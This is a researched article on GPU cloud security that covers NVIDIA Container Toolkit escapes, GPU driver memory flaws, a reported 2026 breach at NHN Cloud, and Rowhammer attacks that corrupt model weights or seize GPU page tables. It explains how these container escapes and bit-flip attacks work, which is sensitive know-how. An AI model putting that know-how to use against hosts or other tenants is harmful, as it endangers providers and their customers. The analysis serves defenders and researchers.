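Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit on September 26. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the new version skipped folders and symbolic links when it mounted libraries. This blocked the method Wiz had used, but it did not close every gap between the toolkit checking a path and using it.

In October, Trend Micro's researchers studied the update and found that a specially made container could still reach the host's files. Their example uses two containers with linked storage, and this time the attacker has to win a race condition. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing that the fix was incomplete, so both may have found the problem independently. The remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359.

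NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.4, in February 2025. Until then, even providers that had installed the September update the day it came out were exposed if they used the toolkit's default configuration. Wiz withheld the technical details during those months, which looks like the right decision in hindsight.

The second repair, version 1.17.4, stopped mounting compatibility libraries from the container image unless an operator enabled it. NVIDIA warns users about the changed default in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record. Trend Micro considers 1.17.4 still exploitable when the old behaviour is switched back on, so NVIDIA apparently disabled the dangerous operation by default without making it safe.

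Between these two repairs, NVIDIA fixed several other flaws that began with a malicious image. Version 1.17.0 fixed a flaw in which symbolic links created by the toolkit during start-up could lead out of the container. Version 1.17.3 fixed three more. One of the toolkit flaws from this period let an image modify a program on the host, according to GCVE. Another gave an image's code access to the host's devices, but only in an unusual configuration, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-0136*. With version 1.17.3, the toolkit also began running a temporary copy of the host program that updates the library index, which presumably keeps a hostile container away from the original.

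Mounts can also cause a denial of service without an escape. Trend Micro found that Docker on Linux could leave old entries in the host's mount table after certain containers stopped. Enough of these containers could make the table so large that Docker couldn't start new containers and administrators couldn't log in remotely. Every tenant on the machine would lose service. Trend Micro wasn't sure whether the fault was in Docker or the Linux kernel.

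### CVE-2025-23266: a hook with the attacker's settings

Some customers needed the compatibility libraries that version 1.17.4 had disabled. NVIDIA restored the feature in version 1.17.5 through a separate hook. Wiz traced NVIDIAScape, the flaw mentioned in the first section, to that hook.

The flaw involved environment variables, not paths and mounts. Environment variables are named settings that a Linux program receives when it starts. Images normally set some for the programs inside them, for example to tell them where to find their data. But some environment variables affect how Linux starts a program. One of them makes the program load an extra library, whose code then runs as part of the program.

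The toolkit's older hook was a "prestart" hook, a type that Wiz says runs in a clean environment. The new one was a "createContainer" hook, which inherits the image's environment variables unless its developer prevents this, and NVIDIA's developers hadn't. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working directory, so it could load a library that the attacker had put in the image. The library's code then ran on the host as root.

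This vulnerability was much simpler to exploit than CVE-2024-0132. An attacker didn't have to make folders and links change at the right moment, and Wiz needed only three lines in a Dockerfile.

Wiz researchers Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari submitted the flaw on May 17, 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate new attacks and the organisers pass the details to the manufacturers. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Wiz published a full explanation with a working example on July 17, so operators who relied on the bulletin had two days to update before it appeared. On July 18 the US agency CISA listed no known exploitation in the flaw's CVE record.

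Version 1.17.8 contains the fix, but an operator could easily have missed its importance. NVIDIA had said that 1.16.2 included "critical security updates", but in its release notes it called 1.17.8 a bugfix release and didn't mention the flaw. One listed change gives hooks their own environment variable for debugging. This may well be the fix, because a hook with its own list of settings doesn't inherit the image's.

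NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces in full, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected by NVIDIAScape, but versions before 1.17.5 only if the installation uses CDI. Anyone who had relied on CDI to avoid CVE-2024-0132 was therefore exposed to NVIDIAScape even on those older versions.

Sources differ on which versions of the GPU Operator are affected. NVIDIA's bulletin lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected and 25.3.1 as fixed. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, and GitLab's advisory database lists 25.3.2 as the fixed version. NVIDIA's bulletin is the better guide because NVIDIA makes the software, but administrators with doubts can check which version of the toolkit is on their nodes. Even an older GPU Operator can install toolkit 1.17.8 if the administrator specifies it. For those who couldn't update immediately, NVIDIA's workaround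 was to disable the compatibility hook.

The same bulletin covers CVE-2025-23267, which two researchers at Huawei Cloud found in the hook that updates the library index. A malicious image could make this hook follow a link it shouldn't. NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.5 because an attacker could use it to tamper with data or shut the system down, though not to read data.

### What the escape reached at Replicate and DigitalOcean

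Ben-Sasson and Riancho used CVE-2024-0132, then a new flaw, to get into both Replicate and DigitalOcean. The escape gave them access to one machine at each company, and they tested how much more they could reach from there.

Replicate runs AI models for its customers, who package them as containers with a tool called Cog. The researchers uploaded a malicious package, escaped to the node that ran it, and searched the node's files. They found a Redis password in information about the running programs. Replicate used Redis, a database, as a central task queue, where users' prompts waited until a model was ready for them. The models' predictions returned through the same queue. With the password, an attacker could have read or interfered with prompts and predictions for both public and private models. This included changing the answers of models on machines the attacker had not broken into.

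At DigitalOcean, the researchers targeted Paperspace, the company's service for renting GPUs. The escape again gave them a node's files, which included Kubernetes credentials that worked for a cluster of 727 nodes. In their slides, Ben-Sasson and Riancho use these credentials to look up a container and the stored secret for downloading its image. The container appears to be one of Riancho's own tests rather than a customer's. According to the slides, an attacker could have reached customers' models, source code and secrets.

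What each provider kept on its nodes determined how far the researchers could get. The same escape would have exposed far fewer customers if a node had held only the credentials for its own jobs.

Other companies were exposed too. Wiz says it identified several vulnerable cloud providers, and that in some cases an attacker could have taken over an entire Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. The researchers worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problems before describing them publicly.

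### Why the flaws keep coming back

In each of these flaws, a program with control of the host acted on something that an image's author had chosen. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker who lacks the power to do something gets a more powerful program to do it for her. The flaws don't have much in common at the level of code. One was an outdated check, another was a list of settings that nobody had cleared, and a third was a link that a hook followed.

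NVIDIA has tried several remedies. Version 1.16.2 added checks, but researchers found a way around them a few weeks later. Ignoring the image's libraries worked better, but NVIDIA later brought the feature back in another form because customers needed it. To limit what a hook could do, NVIDIA gave the library index hook a more isolated view of the system in version 1.17.7, though its bulletin still lists that version as affected by the flaw in that hook. Version 1.18.0 then made CDI the default and kept the older start-up method as a fallback. CDI leaves out the code behind CVE-2024-0132, but it also uses hooks, and NVIDIAScape showed that a hook can be dangerous on its own.

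The number of flaws found in the toolkit may reflect how much attention it gets. It's open source, nearly every AI provider uses it, and finding a container escape makes a researcher's reputation. Many less famous programs would probably look as bad under the same scrutiny. That doesn't help providers much, because attackers have the same reasons to study the toolkit. This kind of mistake will remain possible as long as privileged software has to prepare containers using files that strangers supplied.

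Another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, appeared on July 1, 2026. It is also a gap between checking something and using it, and an attacker could exploit it to run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions through 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. The GPU Operator is affected up to version 26.3.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The public descriptions don't identify the file or step involved, so it's hard to say how closely the flaw resembles the one from 2024.

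| Flaw | What went wrong | Score | Repaired toolkit | Repaired GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A mount changed where a checked path led | 9.0 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | 24.6.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A path could still change after the check | 8.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A hook inherited the image's settings | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | A hook followed a link from the image | 8.5 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
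| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | Later than 26.3.1 |

The 2026 flaw's score of 8.5 is for an attacker who already has a basic account, such as a paying customer. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it 8.3, for an attacker who has no account but needs someone else to act, which would fit an engineer running a malicious image. Both scenarios are realistic, and a provider that rents GPUs to the public has to worry about the first.

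Stack.watch's list of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA products includes no further flaws in the toolkit or the GPU Operator among those published between October 13 and November 17, 2026. It does include a closely related flaw in Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on large clusters and that NVIDIA now maintains. When Slurm cleaned up after a container, it could follow a symbolic link to the wrong place, which could let an attacker delete other people's files on the node.

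Red Hat found no acceptable workaround for the 2026 toolkit flaw, so operators had to wait for an update. Amazon released one for its version of Linux on July 20, nineteen days after the flaw became public. Others took much longer with earlier fixes, and a 2026 audit of GPU clouds still found toolkits without them. Wiz advises assuming that the container layer has an undiscovered flaw and putting a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each tenant.

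## Flaws in GPU drivers and virtual GPU software

An attacker can target a host through its GPU driver even if the host's container toolkit is secure. The toolkit runs mainly while a container starts, but a program needs the driver for as long as it uses the GPU. The driver is part of the host's kernel, so an attacker who corrupts its memory can often take over the host. If she has broken into an inference server that uses a GPU, she can attack the driver from that server's container, whereas she would need to control an image to attack the toolkit.

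### What a program asks of the driver

When a program runs a model, NVIDIA's libraries open the GPU's device files and send commands to the driver, for example to reserve memory or share it with another program. Each command contains sizes and addresses set by the program. The driver has to check all of them, record which resources it has given to each program, and delete those records afterwards.

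The French security company Quarkslab studied the open-source version of the NVIDIA driver's kernel code, which NVIDIA has distributed since 2022 and recommended for servers since 2024. Programs without special privileges can send most of the commands that this code accepts. NVIDIA wrote the commands for its own libraries, but anyone can use the published code to write a program that sends them directly, with values the libraries would never send. Quarkslab did this with the memory-management commands and found two flaws, which NVIDIA fixed in October 2025.

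Containers usually have a filter that limits which kinds of request a program can make to the kernel, but it does little to stop attacks on GPU drivers. GPU programs need to send commands to the driver, so the filter has to allow them, and it can't inspect the data that a command points to, which is often the harmful part.

NVIDIA's Windows driver has the same weakness, because it takes requests from programs with few privileges and runs in the processor's most privileged mode. LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190* examines a flaw in this driver. AMD's GPUs also need a kernel driver that accepts commands from ordinary programs, so its developers have to guard against the same kinds of mistake.

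### Three mistakes with memory

NVIDIA writes the driver mostly in C, a language in which programmers must reserve and release memory themselves. When a program asks for a block of GPU memory, the driver reserves a small piece of kernel memory to record the block's size, location and owner. When the program gives the block back, the driver releases that piece, and the kernel can use it for something else.

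In a use-after-free, one part of the GPU driver frees a record in memory while another part keeps using its address. The memory may by then hold something else, and an attacker tries to fill it with her own data so that the driver reads that data as the original record.

In a double free, the driver releases the same record twice. The kernel may then assign the same memory to two parts of the system at once, so whatever one writes there changes the other's data.

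A race condition is a timing bug that can cause either of these errors. For example, two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, may both call the driver to release the same record. The driver checks that the record still exists before releasing it. If it makes both checks before either release, both checks pass and the driver releases the record twice, causing a double free. Programmers prevent this with a lock that makes the second thread wait. A missing lock is easy to overlook in testing because the code almost always works.

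These errors can give an attacker the whole host because the kernel's memory also holds each program's permissions and the settings that confine a container. An attacker who can change those records can make herself root and remove the restrictions. Fixing any one flaw often takes only a few lines of code, such as an extra lock or a size check, but it leaves all the other commands as exposed as before.

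### The Hexacon attack

*CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the security conference Hexacon by Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's security research group X-Force, described a race condition in NVIDIA's driver that led to a double free. The two researchers tested their attack in a live AI environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where they escaped from a container and took control of the host.

The attack was also reliable, which matters with this kind of flaw because an attacker may need many attempts to win a race, and a failed attempt to corrupt kernel memory often crashes the machine. A provider would probably notice if a customer's container kept crashing its nodes.

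Palmiotti and Lovejoy focused on serverless computing, in which the provider chooses the machine for each customer's container and may put several customers on one machine. An attacker who controlled the host could therefore reach the other customers on it, as the toolkit flaws allowed at Replicate and DigitalOcean. A provider that had since installed every toolkit update would still have been exposed to this flaw.

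Attackers can also use driver bugs to extend an attack that starts elsewhere. GPUBreach first changes bits in the GPU's memory. It can then exploit memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the rest of the machine, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

### The bulletins of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA published security bulletins covering 114 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the display driver, which is also used for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. They included use-after-free errors, out-of-bounds reads and writes, and integer overflows in size values. The possible effects ranged from a crash to running code with higher privileges.

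None of the 98 was rated critical, but these ratings can understate the risk to a GPU cloud because CVSS lowers a flaw's score if the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. A typical kernel flaw that turns an ordinary account into root scores 7.8, which counts as high. The need for prior access is a real obstacle on an office computer, but every paying customer of a GPU cloud already has that access.

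Installing a new driver is also more disruptive than installing a new toolkit. Linux can't replace the driver while programs are using the GPU, so the provider has to stop its customers' jobs on that machine or move them elsewhere. Some training jobs run for weeks, which gives providers a reason to delay the update, and a customer inside a container can't install it herself.

### Virtual GPUs and the hypervisor

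Security NEXT singles out one critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, which was in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. Drivers inside the virtual machines send some commands, such as those that set up memory, to the software's manager on the hypervisor.

A tenant has root in her own virtual machine, so she can replace NVIDIA's driver there with her own program and send the virtual GPU manager any message she likes. If the manager mishandles a message, the error happens on the host, outside her virtual machine. An attacker who can run code there may be able to control every virtual machine on the host, including those that don't use a GPU.

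An attacker who already has root in her virtual machine would gain little from a flaw in the GPU driver there. Virtual machines are the usual remedy for container escapes, but a flaw in the virtual GPU manager can break their isolation.

A provider can avoid the manager by giving each virtual machine a whole GPU. That is expensive for customers who need only part of one, and it still leaves some of NVIDIA's software in the boundary. Some of the September flaws were in firmware, the software that runs on the GPU itself, and a tenant with a whole GPU still sends commands to the firmware.

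### The NHN Cloud breach

Until late 2026, the best public evidence of attacks through GPU drivers came from researchers. Then NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into its data centre in Gwangju. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026). The Gwangju site is also South Korea's National AI Data Center. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site has operated since October 2023 and runs AI work for about 200 institutions and companies.

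In its notice, published on December 6, NHN Cloud said that the attackers had reached containers in Gwangju, that it had found malware on hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual machines on those hypervisors had communicated with outside servers. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Two days later NHN PAYCO, a payment company in the same group and a customer of NHN Cloud, announced that it had lost the data of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants.

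| Korean time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 29, about 5:25 a.m. | First known intrusion attempt |
| December 5, about 2 to 6 p.m. | Personal data leaves PAYCO's servers |
| December 5 | NHN Cloud confirms that it has had a breach |
| December 6 | NHN Cloud publishes its notice, and PAYCO discovers its own leak |
| December 7, 9 a.m. | NHN Cloud restores customers' access to its programming interface in all regions |
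| December 8 | PAYCO announces the leak |

*NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)* (이, 2026) takes PAYCO's timetable from PAYCO's own statement. NHN Cloud confirmed its breach six days after the first attempt (차, 2026, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 '연쇄 경고등'*). The theft took place that same day, so earlier detection might have prevented it. It isn't clear whether the company confirmed the breach before or after the data left.

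#### Which flaw the attackers used

NHN Cloud blames the breach on NVIDIA's drivers but has not given a CVE number or driver version. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* adds that nobody has said what initial privileges the attackers needed. They may have rented a GPU as customers, or first broken into a customer's container. NHN Cloud has not linked the breach to the flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

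News reports focused on the September bulletins. ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity driver flaws from September 30 and says that nobody knows whether the attackers used any of them. Antipov (2026), in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*, also mentions five. Security NEXT counts 63 high-severity flaws in the display driver, which makes the list of candidates much longer, and the attackers could equally have used an older flaw or one that NVIDIA didn't know about.

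NHN Cloud said that it installed security patches after the breach. This is weak evidence that a fix already existed and the company had not applied it, because a company that has just been breached is likely to install every available update, whether or not it fixes the flaw the attackers used.

#### How they got from a container to the hypervisors

NHN Cloud has not explained how the attackers got from containers to hypervisors, which is the most important step for other providers. KBY Technologies noted on December 7 that the company's account did not describe the route. By December 9, Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency, was describing the driver flaw as the way malware reached some of the hypervisors. Its article, *NHN페이코 해킹의 경고…클라우드 뚫리면 고객사도 위험하다* (권, 2026), doesn't give the technical steps either.

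The attackers could plausibly have reached the hypervisors in at least three ways. On many Linux machines the kernel also acts as the hypervisor, so if NHN Cloud ran containers and virtual machines on the same host, one driver flaw could have given the attackers access to both. They could also have escaped from a container into a virtual machine, then used a second flaw, perhaps in virtual GPU software, to escape the virtual machine. Or they could have stolen an administrator's credentials from the first machine and used the company's management tools to install malware on the hypervisors.

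The published details fit the last explanation best. PAYCO said that the attacker used a software flaw to gain administrator rights and then installed malware in the area that manages servers. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. The other two explanations remain possible, and the attackers may have combined methods. But if the attackers got in through the management tools, the separation between virtual machines may have worked as designed and been bypassed.

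#### What the attackers took

*NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출* (김, 2026) notes that NHN Cloud initially said it had confirmed no leak of personal data, but that this statement was soon out of date. According to Yonhap, the company now believes that the intrusion spread from Gwangju to its Pangyo region "through a specific path" and that the attackers took PAYCO's customer database from virtual machines there. Providers often link separate sites like these so that staff can manage one from the other, and an intruder can use the same link.

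PAYCO's service handles payments, and there is no sign in the reports that it needed a GPU. Its customers seem to have lost their data because PAYCO shared a provider with people who needed GPUs.

According to PAYCO, the attackers took users' encrypted names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. They also took dates of birth, sex, nationality and an identifier that links a person's records across services, none of which was encrypted. For some users, they also obtained encrypted national registration numbers and copies of identity documents, along with details of their employment and the source of their money. PAYCO says the attackers did not get passwords, card details or the keys to the encrypted data.

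The last point determines how bad the leak is, so investigators will need to check it carefully. Encryption protects a stolen database from someone who has only the file. But an attacker who controls a hypervisor can in principle read the memory of the virtual machines running on it, including the encryption key, which a program has to keep in memory while it uses the encrypted data.

It is less clear what happened to anyone else. Faisal reports that NHN Cloud said the content of some customers' services was exposed, but ThreatRoundup, KBY Technologies and Antipov don't mention such a statement. NHN Cloud also runs separate services for public bodies in both regions. The regional government in Gwangju told Yonhap that these use a different network from the commercial services and that it had found no damage so far. Yonhap adds that a separate network doesn't prove these services are safe,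 because the public and commercial services may still share physical servers or management systems. No report mentions stolen AI models or altered answers, although the break-in started in a data centre built for AI.

#### Who did it, and whether the company was careless

The attackers' identity and aims are unknown. Some people in the industry suspect that they used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing computer defences, but this is unconfirmed. On December 4 a flood of traffic also disrupted access to NHN Cloud's Pyeongchon region, but the company has not linked this to the break-in. 이데일리's *경찰, 'NHN페이코 개인정보 유출' 수사 착수* (2026) reports that police have begun investigating the PAYCO leak.

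차 suggests that NHN Cloud had neglected security. Between 2023 and 2025 its revenue rose by 53%, while its security staff fell from 38.8 to 37.8 and the share of revenue it spent on security fell from 4.5% to 3.01%. But the revenue figures in the same article imply that its security spending stayed roughly level, at about 6.4 billion won in 2023 and 6.5 billion in 2025. It also still spent a larger share of revenue on security than its rivals Naver Cloud (2.61%) and KT Cloud (1.66%). A fairer criticism is that its security spending didn't grow with its business.

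Knowing which flaw the attackers used would be better evidence. If NVIDIA had fixed it by September 30, NHN Cloud had at least two months to install the update. If NVIDIA had no fix, prompt updates would not have kept the attackers out, and it would be more useful to ask why they could get from a GPU machine in Gwangju to a payment database in Pangyo.

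## Changing bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips, which NVIDIA can't repair by sending out new code as it can with a faulty driver. A program changes stored bits by accessing neighbouring rows of memory very many times, without needing permission to write to the bits it changes. An attacker who has rented a GPU or broken into an inference server's container can try this with an ordinary GPU program.

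Researchers have published work on Rowhammer in main memory since 2014. In 2025 a group at the University of Toronto became the first to make it work on the memory of a separate graphics card, and used it to damage AI models. By August 2026 the same group had gained root on a host whose GPU had error correction switched on, the defence NVIDIA recommended.

### How reading one row changes another

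A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every bit regularly by reading it and writing it back. GDDR6, the type of memory on many NVIDIA graphics cards, refreshes every bit at least once every 32 milliseconds.

The cells form rows, and the rows form large blocks called banks. To read any cell, the chip opens the whole row, copies its contents to a buffer, and closes the row before opening another in the same bank. Each opening makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. Normally this does no harm, because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program opens one row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value, and the refresh then writes that value back at full strength.

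Newer chips are easier to disturb because their cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of times a row had to be opened to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of main memory, to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers responded with a defence inside the chip that looks for rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers get past it by opening decoy rows, which it tracks instead.

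### Why GPUs looked hard to attack

GPU memory has the same kind of cells, but an attacker needs to know which addresses are neighbours inside the chip. NVIDIA doesn't publish the layout, and its GPUs hide physical addresses even from administrators. A read from GPU memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as a read from main memory, and GPU memory often refreshes its cells sooner, so a simple attack can't make enough reads before the next refresh. The memory makers had also kept the details of their built-in defence secret.

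The Toronto researchers worked out the memory layout by timing reads, since switching between two rows of one bank takes longer than staying in one row. They made up for the slow reads by using the GPU's ability to run many threads at once. This brought them close to the maximum of about 500,000 row openings in each refresh cycle.

### One flipped bit in a model

The team tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found eight flipped bits in four of its memory banks, which together hold about half a gigabyte. A single flipped bit can ruin a model if it is in the wrong place.

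Many models store their weights, the numbers they learned in training, in half precision, a format with 16 bits per number. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent of a power of two, and ten give the finer digits. The computer finds the exponent by reading its five bits as a whole number and subtracting 15.

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits are 01110, which is 14. Flipping the leading exponent bit to 1 adds 16, so the exponent bits become 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. That one flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. Flipping the last of the 16 bits would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

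Most weights can grow in this way because they lie between −2 and 2, where every half-precision number has 0 as its leading exponent bit. When the model multiplies the huge weight by its inputs and adds the result to thousands of ordinary ones, the ordinary ones barely affect the sum. The error then passes through all the later layers.

Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, and a single bit flip cut their accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. The same five models normally scored between 57% and 80% in the group's later tests, so the loss was almost total.

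The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared a GPU, the victim's weights ended up on a weak memory cell, and ECC (error-correcting code, extra bits that help repair small memory errors) was off. The attacker also couldn't choose the damaged model's answers, and the owner would probably soon notice that the model was getting nearly everything wrong.

### Page tables and control of the GPU

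In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) covered three new attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that flipped bits to take control of a machine. All three targeted the GPU's page tables, the records that control which memory a program may use.

Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones using page tables. Each page table entry gives the real location of a block of memory, called a page. Only the driver is supposed to write these entries, which is how it keeps one program out of another's data. But the page tables are in the GPU's own memory, where their bits can flip like any others.

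If a page table entry points to a page of the attacker's own data, flipping a bit in the entry's location field makes it point somewhere else. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a flip that moved the location by 16 MB. If the new location happens to hold another of the attacker's page tables, she can edit that table as if it were ordinary data. She can then write entries that point to any page on the GPU, without any more flips. Each entry also records whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so she can try to reach the host in the same way.

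NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables in a separate area from programs' data. All three teams found that once they filled this area, the driver put new page tables among the ordinary data, close enough for Rowhammer to reach.

Most flips are useless for this purpose because they hit the wrong part of an entry or make it point to an unsuitable place. *GPUBreach* reports 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of them suitable. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that about 9% of flips were usable. An attacker therefore benefits from finding many flips quickly, and much of the work in 2026 went into that.

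In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a page directory, which is one level above the page tables. Its entries hold the page tables' locations, so flipping a bit in one can send the GPU to a fake page table that the attacker wrote.

| Attack | Hardware | Flips found | Result | Does the IOMMU protect the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 (16 of 17 cards had flips) | 129 per bank on average | Reads and writes all GPU and host memory, in about 63 seconds | Yes |
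| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Reads and writes GPU and host memory, gains root | Yes |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks | Reads and writes all GPU memory, gains root on the host | No |

The GeForge counts come from Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The teams searched different amounts of memory, so the totals in the table aren't directly comparable. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) converts them to flips per gigabyte on the A6000, using the GDDRHammer team's main test card. GeForge had 18, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758.

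GDDRHammer also provides the best evidence of how common the weakness is, because Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards. Sixteen of the 17 A6000s had bit flips, and the most vulnerable of those 16 had about 17 times as many per gigabyte as the least vulnerable. The eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada, had no flips.

An attacker who controls GPU memory can do much more to a model than GPUHammer did, such as copy its weights or change the code that runs it. GPUBreach altered one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic that most models use. The accuracy of the same five image models fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the damage, because it was in the library's code on the GPU, which users can't normally inspect.

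### The IOMMU and the driver's trust in the GPU

The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Without those limits, an attacker who controls the GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, including the kernel's record of who has root. GDDRHammer and GeForge both relied on this. According to Schneier on Security, the IOMMU is off by default in the start-up settings of the affected machines. Switching it on protects the host from these two attacks, but not other programs on the same GPU, because their data never leaves the GPU's memory.

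GPUBreach can take over the host even with the IOMMU on. The driver sets aside some of the host's memory for exchanging messages with the GPU, and the IOMMU lets the GPU write there. Normally only trusted parts of the GPU, such as its built-in management processor, write these messages, so NVIDIA's developers saw little need to check them.

An attacker who controls the GPU's memory access can forge a message to the driver. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the forged message specified a length greater than the driver had room for. The driver copied the whole message anyway and overwrote other kernel data, which eventually gave the attacker root. The IOMMU worked correctly but didn't prevent the attack, because it checks where the GPU writes and the GPU wrote only where it was allowed to.

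This was an ordinary driver flaw, and NVIDIA fixes many like it, but an attacker could reach it only after taking over the GPU. The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. NVIDIA's build process had removed the checks in some of those places from the released driver because the developers had written them as debugging aids. vLLM's developers made a similar mistake with `assert`.

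The attack also depends on conditions that may not hold everywhere. The attacker has to learn the location of certain kernel data by some other means, and needs a memory-sharing feature that NVIDIA's software disables when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. The researchers didn't test the attack on MIG partitions.

### What ECC can repair

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised its customers to switch on ECC. From the errors they caused on an A6000, the GPUThor researchers concluded that the card stores eight check bits with every 16 bytes of data. Together these bits make up one code word. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four places. What happens after an error depends on how many bits have flipped:

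- One flip leaves the word one step from the original and at least three steps from every other valid combination. The GPU restores the nearest one, which is correct.
- Two flips can leave the word halfway between valid combinations. The GPU can tell that something is wrong, but it has no way to work out which combination was the original, so it reports an error it can't correct.
- Three flips can leave the word one step from a valid combination that is wrong. The GPU then changes a fourth bit, counts the error as corrected, and passes on bad data.

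ECC stopped the earlier attacks when it was on, because they produced so few flips that two in the same word were very unlikely. ECC is usually off on cards with GDDR6 memory because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

### GPUThor

GPUThor produces far more bit flips than earlier attacks, which used most of their memory accesses to divert the chip's defence. GPUThor directs many more of its accesses at the rows next to its target. The researchers tested it on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, with ECC off, and searched four banks on each card.

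| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's method | Flips with GPUThor | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

With this many flips, the whole attack, from finding a suitable flip to controlling the GPU's page tables, took about a minute on each card. GPUHammer's method had taken almost 22 hours on the A6000.

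Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers turn ECC on. The results in the table suggest that the A5000 would do worse than the A6000, but nobody has shown it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on.

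With ECC enabled on the A6000, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. They searched only four of the card's 384 banks, so there are probably more errors it would correct wrongly.

Even the detected errors are useful to an attacker, because each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers caused about one an hour, and they estimate that at that rate an attacker could put a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in a single bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card's self-reported status qualified it for a free replacement from NVIDIA, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

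The researchers also gained root with ECC on, in two ways. The first used the error that the card had wrongly corrected. Since nothing crashed, they could continue as in GPUBreach, and they succeeded even with the IOMMU on. The second used detected errors, 26 of which were in suitable places. After the card detects an error, its programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them, and they can still use the corrupted page table during that time. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to change their own privileges on the host. This worked only with the IOMMU off, because with it on they would have had to go through the driver, which takes too long.

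With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the evidence for gaining root is a single error on a single card. That is enough to prove that the two together aren't a complete defence, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. ECC also made the attack much slower. It took about four days to find suitable cells without triggering errors that would make the card replace the affected row. An attacker who has broken into somebody else's container might be discovered in that time, but the delay is no great obstacle to a customer who rents a GPU by the month.

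### NVIDIA's response and the remaining repairs

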